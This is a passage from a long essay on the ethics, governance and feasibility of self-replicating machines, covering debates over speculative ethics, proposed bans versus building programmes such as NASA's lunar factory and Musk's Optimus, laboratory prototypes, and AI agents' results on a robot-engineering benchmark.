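The charge of paternalism also depends on what a plan tries to do. A plan that keeps options open imposes less on future people than one that tells them how to live. If engineers release a machine that nobody can switch off, people in 2100 will have to live with it whatever their values are, but a working stop signal would let them decide whether to keep it running. Avoiding the subject therefore isn't neutral, because it could leave them without that choice.

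Even so, keeping options open takes some foresight. De Jong points out that designers can't make a technology adaptable without some idea of the problems it may face. A stop signal would help if the machines were consuming a forest, but it would be much less useful if a country had come to depend on them for its food.

Other philosophers defend speculation without treating it as a forecast. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculative thinking can bring out neglected values and let people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, concedes more to Nordmann, agreeing that reflection on speculative technologies is not applied ethics. He says people must first clarify what kind of knowledge the speculation contains, and he calls this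 work explorative philosophy. It involves examining what a vision means, what assumptions about human beings it rests on and how much anyone could know about it.

*Hermeneutic technology assessment* (Mehnert and Grunwald, 2024) explains that this kind of assessment studies the images of the future that people hold today, since nobody has direct access to the future itself. There are many such images of self-replicating machines. Comparing Etzler's mechanized paradise with Dyson's more guarded vision shows some of what each man wanted and feared. It could also help planners notice assumptions they had taken from older writers. But it can't replace the engineering needed to stop a runaway machine.

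### Preparing for several futures at once

Planners might try to avoid the problem of prediction by preparing for several possible futures, an approach its supporters call anticipatory governance. They want researchers, officials and the public to explore scenarios together while a technology is still developing, and to adjust the research as they learn.

Nordmann thinks that calling a scenario "plausible" instead of "likely" doesn't make a world transformed by new technologies any easier to know. He has no objection to preparing for accidents in the world as we know it. Firefighters can train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station, and learner drivers can be taught that a child may run after a ball, because versions of these events have happened before.

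He also thinks the attempt can do harm. It encourages the illusion that people can control history, and it can distract them from what is happening now. His example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. The idea was old, but it surprised policymakers because they were looking for the future of energy in the latest scientific developments.

This distinction is useful for self-replicating machines, although the boundary is less clear than Nordmann suggests. Governments have dealt with computer worms, invasive species, polluting factories and monopolies, so they could prepare for a replicator that caused similar trouble. They have no close precedent for a population of evolving machines that competes with living things for materials. Invasive plants are a partial precedent, though, and someone has to judge how close a precedent must be to count.

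David Guston, who helped develop anticipatory governance, worried that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann answered that people can imagine a better world, and work towards it, without treating it as something that is coming. They can judge an imagined society as travellers judge a foreign country, by asking whether they would want to live that way. He thought that calling it a possible future makes this harder, because people then tend to ask only how to prepare for it or prevent it.

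The later defence *Responsibility through Anticipation* (Urueña, 2022) argues that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. People can use a scenario to predict what will happen, plan a route towards a goal, explore alternatives, or examine the assumptions of whoever wrote it. Nordmann's criticism applies best to prediction, which the founders of anticipatory governance also rejected.

Urueña uses the molecular manufacturing example to show where the reasoning goes wrong. Somebody imagines that the technology will arrive within 20 to 50 years and produce abundance. They accept this as plausible without checking it, stop considering alternatives, and treat the scenario as a future to which society must adapt. They then conclude that the economy needs to be reorganized. Imagining the scenario is fine, but the mistakes come in the steps that follow. Comparing several scenarios helps correct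 them, although Urueña accepts that any such exercise still takes some assumptions for granted.

The assumption that self-replicating machines will work deserves particular suspicion. A planning group might believe it had covered a wide range of futures by considering a lunar factory that imports its microchips, a desert factory that makes everything itself and a swarm of evolving machines, but all three scenarios contain a working self-replicating machine. The group should include at least one future in which engineers never get the machines to work, and one in which they succeed but ordinary factories are cheaper.

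De Jong offers a way to decide which questions are worth asking at each stage, building on a nine-level scale of technological readiness that NASA originally developed.

| Readiness level | State of the technology | What ethicists should mainly study |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Research, up to a proof of concept | The visions, promises and assumptions behind it |
| 4–6 | Tested prototypes | Those visions, and increasingly the likely effects of particular devices |
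| 7–9 | Demonstration in real conditions, then deployment | Its actual and expected effects |

Large physical replicators belong near the bottom of this scale and computer worms at the top. Even Brey (2012), who developed a method for anticipating the ethical problems of new technologies, accepts that reflection on consequences may be "wholly speculative" during basic research. De Jong treats the scale as a rule of thumb and would allow exceptions for potential catastrophes. Self-replicating machines might also need an exception because the scale assumes that people decide when a technology leaves the laboratory. A machine that could copy itself outdoors might spread before anyone decided to release it.

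### What Nordmann would still allow

Nordmann's position leaves planners with a good deal to do. He wants ethicists to examine what already exists, such as the promises scientists make, the visions in funding applications and the way governments divide research money. He thinks they can do this without first deciding how likely a scenario is, because if people use a vision of the future to justify research today, that is reason enough to question it.

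If a space agency proposed to fund a factory that makes most of its own parts, reviewers could ask what share of the parts it has made so far, which ones it can't make, and whether the missing few per cent are the hardest to make. They could also ask why the agency prefers it to an ordinary factory and who would own the machines. None of these questions requires a forecast for 2100. Taylor and Dorin's observation that research on replicators continues is a better argument for this kind of scrutiny than for planning a new society.

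Nordmann would also permit some research into feasibility. According to *Against nanoethics*, a Soft Machines blog post about one of his talks, he supported a call for a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. He also wanted historians and statisticians to assess claims that technology progresses exponentially. A similar study of self-replicating machines could narrow the range of probabilities that makes the value of planning hard to calculate.

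He doesn't object to thought experiments either. Philosophers can ask what people would do if machines supplied all their needs, provided they use the answer to learn about people and don't present it as foresight. He also accepts vigilance, by which he means tracking a technology's consequences as they appear and keeping institutions ready to respond.

Someone would have to organize all this. Nordmann and Rip complain that scientists and promoters have little incentive to check one another's promises, and that few institutions hold them to account. Discussion alone may not be enough, since Shelley-Egan and De Jong recall that debate about the responsible development of nanotechnology often became an open-ended conversation that everyone could join without having to make decisions that would disadvantage anyone. A review of a self-replicating factory would be more useful if the reviewers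 could refuse to fund the factory.

The scrutiny also depends on access to the research. Nordmann is confident that plans for the future are "all on the table" in published roadmaps, reports and grant proposals. That may be true of a university laboratory or a civilian space agency. A military laboratory working on self-replicating weapons would have good reasons to keep its plans secret, and a private company might do the same to protect its designs.

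## The cases for banning the machines and for building them without delay

Refusing to fund one factory doesn't settle whether anyone should build self-replicating machines. Some people would ban them, or at least the dangerous kinds, so that nobody has to learn to live with them. Others would start building now and fix problems as they appear. Both groups hope that one decision can replace most of the planning.

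### Butler's war on the machines

The first call for a ban came in June 1863, long before anyone had designed a self-replicating machine. The English writer Samuel Butler, then working in New Zealand, made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper signed "Cellarius". He applied Charles Darwin's new theory of evolution to machinery, arguing that machines had improved much faster than animals or plants ever had and that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors.

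Butler expected the machines to be kind masters at first. He reasoned that they would still need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring (Taylor and Dorin, 2018, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*). But machines were already helping to make other machines, and he imagined a time when they could reproduce by themselves. People would then no longer be protected by their usefulness. At the end of his letter, which the technology site TechSpot quotes, he called for an immediate "war to the death" and wrote that "every machine of every sort should be destroyed."

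It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. Two years later he wrote in the same newspaper that machines were extensions of the human body and could improve the species. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) returned to the fear. It argues that machines don't have to copy themselves one by one, because a society of machines can reproduce together, and that people will help them do it because better machines are profitable. The Erewhonians are convinced. After years of quarrelling over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen used, they agree on a cut-off and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

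Butler's quarrel over the mangle is a joke, but anyone who drafts a ban will have the same quarrel about which machines to include. If any machine could be the ancestor of a dangerous one, no partial ban is safe, and Butler's demand for a total ban follows. Hardly anyone would give up ploughs and printing presses for that. Butler's point about profit also weakens his case, because buyers who reward people for improving machines would also reward them for breaking the ban.

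### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, wanted to give up much less. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he singled out robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves.

Replication increases the harm one person can do. An attacker who wants to do 1,000 times as much damage with bombs needs roughly 1,000 times as many bombs. But a single machine that can copy itself using materials and energy from its surroundings becomes about 1,000 machines after ten doublings. If the machines doubled every day, an attacker who released one would be only about ten days behind an attacker who released 1,000.

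Joy also thought many more people would be able to do such harm. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large operations. He expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which people can copy freely. More groups with that knowledge would mean more risk, even if no group became more careless or malicious. For example, if each group able to build a dangerous replicator had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of releasing one, through malice or by mistake, the chance of at least one release in a year would be about 1% with 10 groups and about 63% with 1,000.

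Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." He didn't trust defences against them. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose books popularized molecular manufacturing, had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines that would work like an immune system for the living world. Joy objected that it might attack the living world itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body.

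Joy found a precedent in the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. In his account, the United States realized that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. International conventions extended the policy to other countries, covering biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

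This reasoning fits replicators well, provided they can get what they need from ordinary surroundings on Earth. It doesn't fit a factory that depends on deliveries of microchips, because a saboteur who stole the factory couldn't copy it without them. Joy was also wrong about timing. He thought the breakthrough that would make molecular assemblers possible would probably come within 20 years, and it didn't. He could still be right about what would follow such a breakthrough, but a society that gave up the research in 2000 would have gone without it for at least two decades when it didn't need the protection.

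### Whether a ban would hold

Joy admitted that verification would be difficult, and said the difficulty depends on how hard it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. In 1945, nuclear technology divided fairly well into military and commercial uses, and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. But companies would develop replicators for ordinary commercial reasons, so inspectors would need access to private laboratories and computer files. Joy expected strong resistance from people defending their privacy and trade secrets. He suggested new protections for intellectual property, and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations even when doing so would seriously harm them.

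The Biological Weapons Convention, Joy's own precedent, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. A ban on replicators would have to work better than that, because Joy argues that a single violation could be enough to cause disaster. In the illustration above, a ban that cut the number of capable groups from 1,000 to 10 would reduce the yearly chance of a release from 63% to 1%, but the chance of at least one release over 50 years would still be about 39%. An imperfect ban would gain time, and its supporters would need to say how they would use it.

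Freitas and Merkle think a general ban on molecular manufacturing would make the world more dangerous. They expect attempts to block the research to fail, because responsible laboratories would obey and give up their work on defences while others carried on. Freitas had concluded that countermeasures against runaway replicators were feasible but would take significant effort to develop. In late 2000 Joy called the idea of a shield against them "outlandishly dangerous." By 2003 he had moved much closer to his critics' position, saying that people should do what they could to "give the good guys a head start."

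The argument about defences depends on who produces the science. A ban mainly disarms the people who obey it if secretive governments can do the research alone, but if those governments rely on papers from open laboratories, stopping those laboratories would slow everyone down. Freitas and Merkle quote the lawyer Glenn Reynolds, who recalls that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, with the result that "German missiles bombarded London rather than the other way around." But the missiles came nearly seventy years after the law, and many other things could explain Germany's lead.

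The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied that the technologies were inevitable. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight rather than a ban. Even if he was right that the technologies were inevitable, a ban could still give people more time to prepare, for example by delaying a machine's arrival from 2040 to 2080.

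A broad ban would also give up the benefits. Joy was willing to accept that because he thought people's material needs were limited, though someone waiting for a medical treatment might disagree. But according to a 2004 paper by Drexler that Freitas and Merkle quote, highly productive nanofactories would not require machines that copy themselves autonomously. If that is correct, a society would lose very little by banning only free-living replicators, and far more by banning the whole field.

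### Banning only the dangerous machines

Freitas and Merkle therefore propose a partial ban. They would prohibit any artificial physical replicator that is not "inherently safe," which they define as designed so that it cannot survive mutation, evolve, or compete with living things for resources. They want national and international enforcement, backed by monitoring and by defences against anyone who builds the machines anyway. In 2000, Freitas had similarly called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with foraging replicators made of nonbiological hardware. He exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation.

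Freitas and Merkle point out that governments already regulate dangerous technologies by limiting who can use them. Anyone can buy a highway flare, but most American states allow only licensed professionals to use stronger explosives, and treaties restrict nuclear explosives to a handful of countries. They also quote an account of what happened when American authorities prohibited genetically engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories. The ban held back the use of microbes to clean up oil for a few years, until scientists improved oil-eating bacteria by other means. After field tests in 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency reported that the microbes removed oil at about a fifth of the usual cost. The ban did limited damage because researchers found another way to get the same result, but they may not find one if replicators are banned.

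Applying the two conditions to particular machines shows where the line falls.

| Machine | Could it evolve? | Would it compete with living things? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory that needs microchips and instructions from Earth | Unlikely | No | Allowed |
| Lunar factory that makes everything and can reprogram itself | Possibly | No | Probably banned |
| Moore's seashore plant, with faithful copying | Unlikely | Yes | Banned |
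| Evolving robots in a sealed laboratory | Yes | No | Banned |

The rule treats the seashore plant sensibly, but it seems too strict about the sealed laboratory, where researchers might learn how machine evolution goes wrong without endangering anyone. It might also outlaw the self-sufficient lunar factory because of an ability the factory probably needs. *More Recent Developments* recounts that NASA's team thought any machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself.

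Proving that a machine complies would be difficult too. An inspector can remove a special ingredient and check that copying stops, but can't test every mutation to show that none would survive. A machine might also change category after the inspection. For example, if a factory receives its building instructions by radio, someone could add enough memory to store them. The factory would then no longer need the transmitter, but it would look the same from outside. By Joy's rule, this makes a partial ban harder to verify than a total one, because inspectors have to find out what is in a machine's memory, while under a total ban any machine caught copying itself is proof of a violation.

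The temptation to cheat would depend on the type of machine. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, judged that tiny machines able to eat their way through the natural world would have essentially no military or commercial value. It worried instead about blackmailers and about hobbyists like those who release computer viruses. Factories would be more tempting, because a company whose growth was limited by imports would have a strong reason to eliminate the last one, even if the factory was legal only because it needed that import.

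The ban would also be easiest to enforce against large machines, which are the easiest to stop by other means. Inspectors can find the mines, furnaces and power supply that a large factory needs, but molecular machines could sit unnoticed in an ordinary laboratory. The ban would also need an exemption for defensive research, since people who test countermeasures may need samples of the banned machines, and every exempt laboratory is another place where an accident could happen.

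A ban on machines that forage freely on Earth looks reasonable even if enforcement is imperfect, because it gives up little and makes open development much harder. The same rule would work poorly for factories, because regulators would have to judge, before engineers had a working example to examine, whether a design could evolve.

### The programmes for building now

NASA's team wanted to provide the working example. *Conclusions and Recommendations* proposes starting with a robot that assembles another robot from supplied parts. In later stages, increasingly complete factories would copy themselves, until they needed only raw materials. People would control the early versions remotely and automate them as the technology matured. The team wanted to start a tentative design for the lunar factory right away but wait for the first results before completing the final design.

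More recent lunar programmes also proceed in steps. In 2013 the planetary scientist Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed sending the Moon a set of equipment, controlled from Earth, that could make only some of its own parts. It would use 3D printers and other tools to make better equipment, and each generation would need less from Earth. Metzger's group thought the discovery of ice at the lunar poles had made this affordable. The engineer Alex Ellery, who is trying to design a replicator that uses only lunar materials, has concentrated on printing electric motors, which he considers a key hurdle. *Are self replicating machines feasible* explains the economic attraction by comparing a better launch vehicle, which might cut the cost of reaching orbit once by about 90%, with a factory that copies itself, which would increase what people could build with every generation.

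Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, has larger ambitions and far more money. In a post of 3 February 2026, which Finviz (2026) reproduces, he wrote that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, "will be the first Von Neumann machine" and could build a civilization by itself on any viable planet. The day before, Fortune (2026) quoted his plan to use revenue from data centres in space to fund "self-growing bases on the Moon." The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft* (2026) reports that in June, when someone asked him whether SpaceX should build a self-replicating spacecraft, he answered that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first one.

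In another post, which the investment platform Webull quotes, he says that about a million Optimus robots and a gigawatt of solar power would make a system capable of "replicating itself entirely from local materials." The replicator would be the whole group, not any single robot.

Musk described the route in more detail in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Elon Musk* (Patel, 2026). The robots would begin with simple, continuous factory work and then help build more robots, which he called closing the "recursive loop." He expected costs to fall very quickly after that. He guessed that the third version of Optimus could do perhaps 10 to 20% of the work people now do in a Tesla factory, and he said almost every component was a custom design with no existing supply chain. A factory where robots assemble robots from purchased materials would be an important step but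 would still lack material closure.

SpaceX is more cautious when it writes to investors. Its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (SpaceX, 2026), states the ultimate aim of building a base on the Moon and cities on other planets, but RTÉ's *AI space data centres may not be commercially viable* reports that the company warned investors that its plans for lunar settlement rely on unproven technologies. The law requires such warnings, so they don't show that Musk privately doubts the plan. His record on dates is a better reason to doubt it. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) recalls that he promised five uncrewed flights to Mars in 2026, then postponed the first departures by about five to seven years.

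Freitas and Merkle's rule would probably prohibit the system Musk describes. If it copied itself entirely from local materials, nobody could stop it by withholding an ingredient, and "any sufficiently large planet" includes Earth. The rule might permit it if the robots had to receive their instructions from outside and couldn't store them, but that would be hard to reconcile with building a civilization by themselves.

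### What builders could learn

Supporters of building first can argue that people learn to control a technology by using it. Freitas and Merkle describe the layers of protection against fire, from kitchen extinguishers and sprinklers to aircraft that drop retardant on burning forests. Nobody could have designed all of these before seeing a fire. Similarly, engineers with a working replicator could measure how often its copies contain errors, which errors the next generation inherits, and whether a stop command still works after ten generations. Joy observed from his own career that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. He meant this as a warning, but it is also a reason to distrust untested safeguards.

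Prototypes are much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. Suppose engineers watch a machine make 1,000 copies and see no dangerous fault. If each copy carries the same independent risk, they can be about 95% confident that the risk is below 0.3% per copy. But a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 3,000 dangerous copies in a population of a million. Insurance could cover a defect that rare in most products, but a faulty replicator could pass its fault on to further copies.

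Delay also does harm, because a programme that starts five years later reaches every milestone five years later, and society loses five years of benefits. That may be a large loss, but exponential growth makes it easy to exaggerate. If machines double every year, the later programme has only one thirty-second as many at any given date while growth continues. Delay would do more harm if a less careful builder used the time to get ahead, which is the worry that led Joy to talk about head starts.

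The Moon seems a sensible place to begin. It has no forests or farms for the machines to consume, and the descendants of a single seed machine would take decades to spread across it even if their number doubled every year. Builders could also try again fairly often. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* (2026) reports that Musk has said SpaceX can launch to the Moon every 10 days but to Mars only every 26 months.

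However, none of these programmes would begin on the Moon. NASA's team wanted its first demonstration in a laboratory on Earth, and Musk wants robots to build robots in factories on Earth. Once engineers have a design that works with lunar rock, they or their competitors may adapt it to rock and soil on Earth. It is also harder to send someone to the Moon to repair a faulty machine or cut its power. And no one can learn from a lunar factory how replicators affect living things, which is what people on Earth would most need to know.

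### Whether anyone would stop

Critics of building first worry that the first design and the first owners will be hard to replace. Later machines may have to use the same parts and software as earlier ones, even if engineers have found something safer. Control could also be as concentrated as it is at SpaceX. According to the company's prospectus, one class of shares carries ten votes each, and Musk "will be able to control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval." If a SpaceX factory began copying itself on the Moon, other shareholders could not outvote him to shut it down. A government could still intervene, but by then it might depend on the company for its own launches.

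The builders can reply that they propose a series of steps and that people can stop after any of them. This is true at the beginning, while people still supply the parts. It becomes less true as the machines take over more of the work. Once the machines need nothing from outside, people can stop them only if the machines still respond to commands or someone can physically disable them.

People may also choose not to stop even when they can. Joy points to the Manhattan Project, which began because scientists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. When Germany surrendered, some physicists suggested stopping, but Robert Oppenheimer argued for carrying on. Joy suspects that the real reason was momentum, since the first test was close, but the United States was still at war with Japan, which could also explain the decision.

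Momentum can build even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose a factory will cost $10 billion and bring $12 billion in benefits. At the start, its sponsors should go ahead only if they expect it to do less than $2 billion in harm. Once they have spent $9 billion, they need only $1 billion more to get the same benefits, so it makes sense to continue unless the expected harm exceeds $11 billion. Evidence that would have prevented the project at the start would no longer be enough to stop it.

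Joy also thought that small, individually sensible advances could add up to great danger, and that the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication might come suddenly and be hard to notice. This seems too pessimistic for large factories, because the last few per cent of closure are the hardest to achieve and outsiders could watch imports shrink. He may be right about molecular machines, because nobody can count their deliveries.

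### What each side would still have to plan

A ban would need a good deal of planning before it could take effect. Governments would have to define the forbidden machines, decide which laboratories may keep them for defensive research, and give inspectors the right to enter private factories. They would also have to agree on how to respond to violations, because a treaty that only made replicators illegal would give officials no guidance on what to do when they found them.

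Builders need to decide in advance what would make them stop, because they will become less willing to stop as the project nears completion. They could agree, for example, not to remove the last import until the stop command has worked in every copy for a set number of generations. Someone with no stake in the factory should judge whether the machines have passed this test. The builders would also have to settle ownership and liability before the copying starts.

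Builders could lose control of a prototype, and someone could break a government's ban. In either case, the builders or the government would need help from people who had prepared for it. A government that stopped funding defences because it had banned the machines could end up worse off than if it had never banned them.

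## How near such machines are

As of the end of 2026, nobody has built a physical machine that makes all, or even most, of its own parts. Engineers have built robots that assemble copies of themselves from ready-made modules, and 3D printers that make some of their own plastic pieces. People call both kinds of machine self-replicating, so it helps to ask what each one copied, what it started with and how much of the work people did.

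The NASA team's 1980 plan, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, has three stages that can serve as a rough scale. In the first, a computer with mechanical arms would assemble another computer and set of arms from finished subassemblies, such as circuit cards and limb joints. In the second, it would start from smaller components, including chips, resistors, motors, bearings and gears. In the third, the arms would also build the machines that make those components. Most laboratory robots that copy themselves are still at the first stage.

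### The lunar factory on paper

NASA's team designed a factory that would start as a 100-ton seed and make another 100 tons of itself each working year. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe robots that would melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs, dig more soil from a pit around the edge and carry it to a chemical plant. Other machines would cast and laser-cut the extracted materials into parts, which robots would assemble into new sections of factory. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts.

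The mass and the copying time were starting assumptions. The team chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered roughly that much, and partly after comparing earlier estimates, which ranged from 15 tons for a partly self-replicating lunar factory to 433 tons for a seed sent to another star. It chose one year in a similar way. It then estimated the weight of each subsystem and found the total consistent with these choices. Freitas and Zachary thought this showed feasibility "at least tentatively," but warned that the numbers were crude.

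The earlier closure estimate, that only 4 to 10% would have to come from Earth, was for plants that did not copy themselves. The NASA team's own calculation covered only chemical elements. It showed that lunar soil contains the right atoms, but it couldn't show that a factory could turn them into a ball bearing.

Parts of the design have become much easier since 1981. The team thought a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Later designers have also proposed smaller seeds. In *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, Ellery (2024) suggests a 10-tonne seed, which would be far cheaper to launch and would need only three or four extra doublings to catch up with NASA's.

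But the smaller designs still don't copy the parts that are hardest to make. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, propose a spacecraft of less than 100 kilograms that could copy about 70% of its own mass using existing or nearly existing technology. It would carry microchips and other microelectronics from Earth. They calculate that such probes would become worthwhile on missions that need more than about a dozen of them. If each copy weighed 100 kilograms, a dozen copies would need 360 kilograms of parts from Earth, more than three times the mass of the original probe. That could still be a good way to explore asteroids, but the number of probes could not keep doubling without more parts from Earth.

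Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, also proposes a factory that is not fully autonomous, because a fully self-replicating one "may not be feasible for a long time." The factory would make simple machines from local materials and get its most complicated machinery from Earth. Astronauts would run a factory on Mars or Mercury, and operators on Earth would run one on the Moon remotely.

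### Robots that assemble robots

One of the newest laboratory results comes from Columbia University. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes robots built from identical modules that snap together with magnets. One version has three modules and another has five. To reproduce, the parent crawls to loose modules and attaches them one at a time until it has enough for a second body. The new modules then fold from a flat sheet into shape, and the two robots twist apart, leaving the parent with all its original modules.

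A human operator did much of the work, watching the robot, choosing each forward step and turn in a web browser, judging by eye whether a module had attached, and triggering the program that separated the two bodies. The group reports one success with each version. The offspring could move around, but nobody has tested whether they can make robots of their own.

Automatic steering would fix only part of this. Each module comes with a battery, two motors, magnets and a small computer, so it is already most of a robot. The Columbia machines are only three or five times as complex as their basic parts, by Chirikjian's measure.

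Hod Lipson, one of the Columbia researchers, co-wrote an earlier paper on self-reproducing modular robots in 2005. According to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier electromechanical work was done in simulation or in structured surroundings, whereas their robots collected modules scattered across an open space. Over two decades, this line of research has therefore made the surroundings less artificial but has not made the modules much simpler.

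Other groups have worked on the parts. In 2007 Kiju Lee and Chirikjian published a demonstration of robotic copying from low-complexity parts. *More Recent Developments* describes a 2017 proposal by Will Langford and colleagues for machines built from just thirteen types of part, covering structure, flexible joints, electronics and motion. That is a small number, but a replicator with production closure would have to make all thirteen types, including the electronics.

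*Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) presents a robot that moves like an inchworm over a lattice and adds blocks to it. Its designers want a starter robot to eventually be able to assemble more robots, but this is still a goal. The modules have joints that melt solder to make a mechanical and an electrical connection at once, so the robot would not have to plug in cables. The modules also contain ordinary small motors and microcontrollers.

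*More Recent Developments* judges that machines in this tradition are also far from evolving, because they take too long to reproduce and need surroundings that are too specialized. A lineage that depends on an operator and a supply of finished modules will not produce many generations. The paper refers readers to a 2020 review by Matthew Moses and Chirikjian for prototypes up to 2019.

### Printing the parts

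A 3D printer can start with much simpler inputs than a box of robot modules. The best-known attempt to use this advantage is RepRap, a printer that makes some of its own plastic structural parts. People buy its motors and electronics and assemble it.

Ellery concentrates on motors because nearly every machine in a factory needs them, including the printer. Once printers can make motors and electronic controllers, he says in *Researchers Developing Self-Replicating 3D Printers for the Moon*, "we can print any kind of robot." His group has now printed a motor. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) reports that earlier "3D-printed" motors contained conventional parts. In the group's motor, the shaft, bearings and bolts are plastic, the rotor is plastic loaded with iron particles, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee printed the permanent magnets.

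The coils caused the most trouble. A motor gets its force from many turns of wire carrying a substantial current. The group tried printing with plastic that contained copper, but hot spots appeared at 3.4 volts and the motor needed 12. It then cut ribbons from copper foil with a machine. Thin ribbons broke when people wound them around the rotor, so the group used wider ones, which left room for only 17 turns on each pole. After assembly by hand, the motor reached about 700 revolutions a minute with very little torque. The researchers judged it too poor for practical use.

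The other printed parts did better. The group's printed version of a small commercial motor, wound with ordinary copper wire, ran at about 54% of the original's speed. This suggests that printed magnets and rotors are already fairly good, and that a machine for drawing and winding wire would help more than another type of printer.

None of the motor's materials came from lunar soil. The iron-filled plastic was a commercial product and the magnets contained rare-earth elements. But *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports a laboratory process that turns simulated lunar highland soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing. Motors can use aluminium wire, so this process could eventually supply the motor project. A machine would still have to wind the coils and assemble the motor without help.

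Electronics are further behind. In Live Science's *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, Ellery expected to have a working printed motor within a few months and thought electronics would probably take much longer. The motor took years. His plans for the Moon use vacuum tubes instead of microchips because tubes are far easier to make. But tubes would make a replicator's controls much bulkier than imported chips would, giving its owners another reason to keep importing chips.

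### Robots in robot factories

Companies have used robots to make robots for decades. Between 1973 and 1976, Japan's industry ministry supported a study of unmanned factories that listed "self-reproduction" among its goals. According to Freitas and Zachary, the study imagined 10 people doing the work of about 750 and led to a seven-year national programme costing 12 billion yen. In 1980, Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant near Mount Fuji where 100 people would supervise robots making other robots.

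Fanuc expected the plant's annual output to grow from $70 million in the first year to $300 million after five years, while its staff doubled to 200. Output per worker would more than double, but the factory would still need more people and more parts from elsewhere as it grew.

In 2026, "robots building robots" still largely means that robots in a plant machine and assemble some of the components, while the plant buys many of the others. Even if Musk's Optimus robots eventually did all the work in a Tesla factory, the factory would still depend on its suppliers.

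Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to make, of which $2,000 pays for final assembly. Even if robots do all the assembly, the other $18,000 still goes to parts and materials such as motors, bearings, batteries, chips and refined metal. A company that wanted production closure would have to build plants for all of these, and then plants for the equipment inside them. Buying from specialists will usually be cheaper. Robot makers on Earth therefore have strong reasons to automate assembly but few to pursue closure, unless a supplier becomes unreliable. On the Moon, freight costs would justify making heavy parts locally long before they justified making chips there, because chips weigh very little.

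### Whether AI can do the engineering

Borgue and Hein thought in 2020 that controlling a large self-replicating system was beyond existing AI, and might require a machine with general human-like intelligence. AI has improved a lot since then. Better AI could help by designing a factory and by running it without people.

*RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard and Georgia Tech, tested some of the skills involved by giving AI coding agents 51 robot engineering tasks, all in simulation. The agents had to operate robots, train software to control them, interpret sensors and design mechanical parts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the 11 set-ups by a wide margin, mainly because they interpreted visual information better. In kitchen tasks, Astra did well with basic camera and robot controls and gained little from the extra tools that helped weaker models.

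Mechanical design was hard for every model. In one task, the agents designed a wheeled base that had to carry any of three robot arms while the arm reached for points on a shelf. Most designs were structurally valid, but when Ma and colleagues scored each base with the arm that suited it worst, all nine models got zero for stability margin. The agents had met the requirements they could see but didn't account for how the weight of a moving arm would affect the base.

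The agents also struggled with conditions they hadn't rehearsed, and a lunar factory would face many of these. Checking their robot-control software during development usually improved it. But on tasks where the final test added disturbances the agents had never seen, scores fell 19 points below the development scores in one set of tasks and 41 points in the other.

These results date from September 2026, and newer models are already available. The results concern engineering skills, and no agent built a physical robot, let alone one that could build another. Still, they suggest that AI is removing the obstacles unevenly, with perception and control improving faster than physical design.

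Better design would not remove the need for testing. Shubov thinks that designing just the part of his factory that shapes metal and assembles machines might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. Suppose it takes 200,000, split equally between theory and experiment. A team of 10,000 experts would need 20 years. If AI made the theoretical half 100 times faster, the project would still take just over 10 years, because somebody would have to cast the parts, run them and see what broke. If robots also doubled the speed of the experiments, it would take about five. Assuming that AI will speed up all the work equally would therefore lead planners to expect the machines too soon, though ignoring AI could make their estimates wrong by decades.

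### How fast an automated industry could double

How fast replicators would multiply is a separate question from when the first one might be built. Shubov points out that most industrial machines take only a few days to produce their own mass in products. A factory takes much longer, because each part of it has to pass through many machines. Suppose making new factory equipment takes 50 steps, each on a different type of machine, and every machine needs five days to process its own mass. If each type makes up an equal share of the factory's mass, the factory needs 250 days to copy itself, even if no machine ever waits for another.

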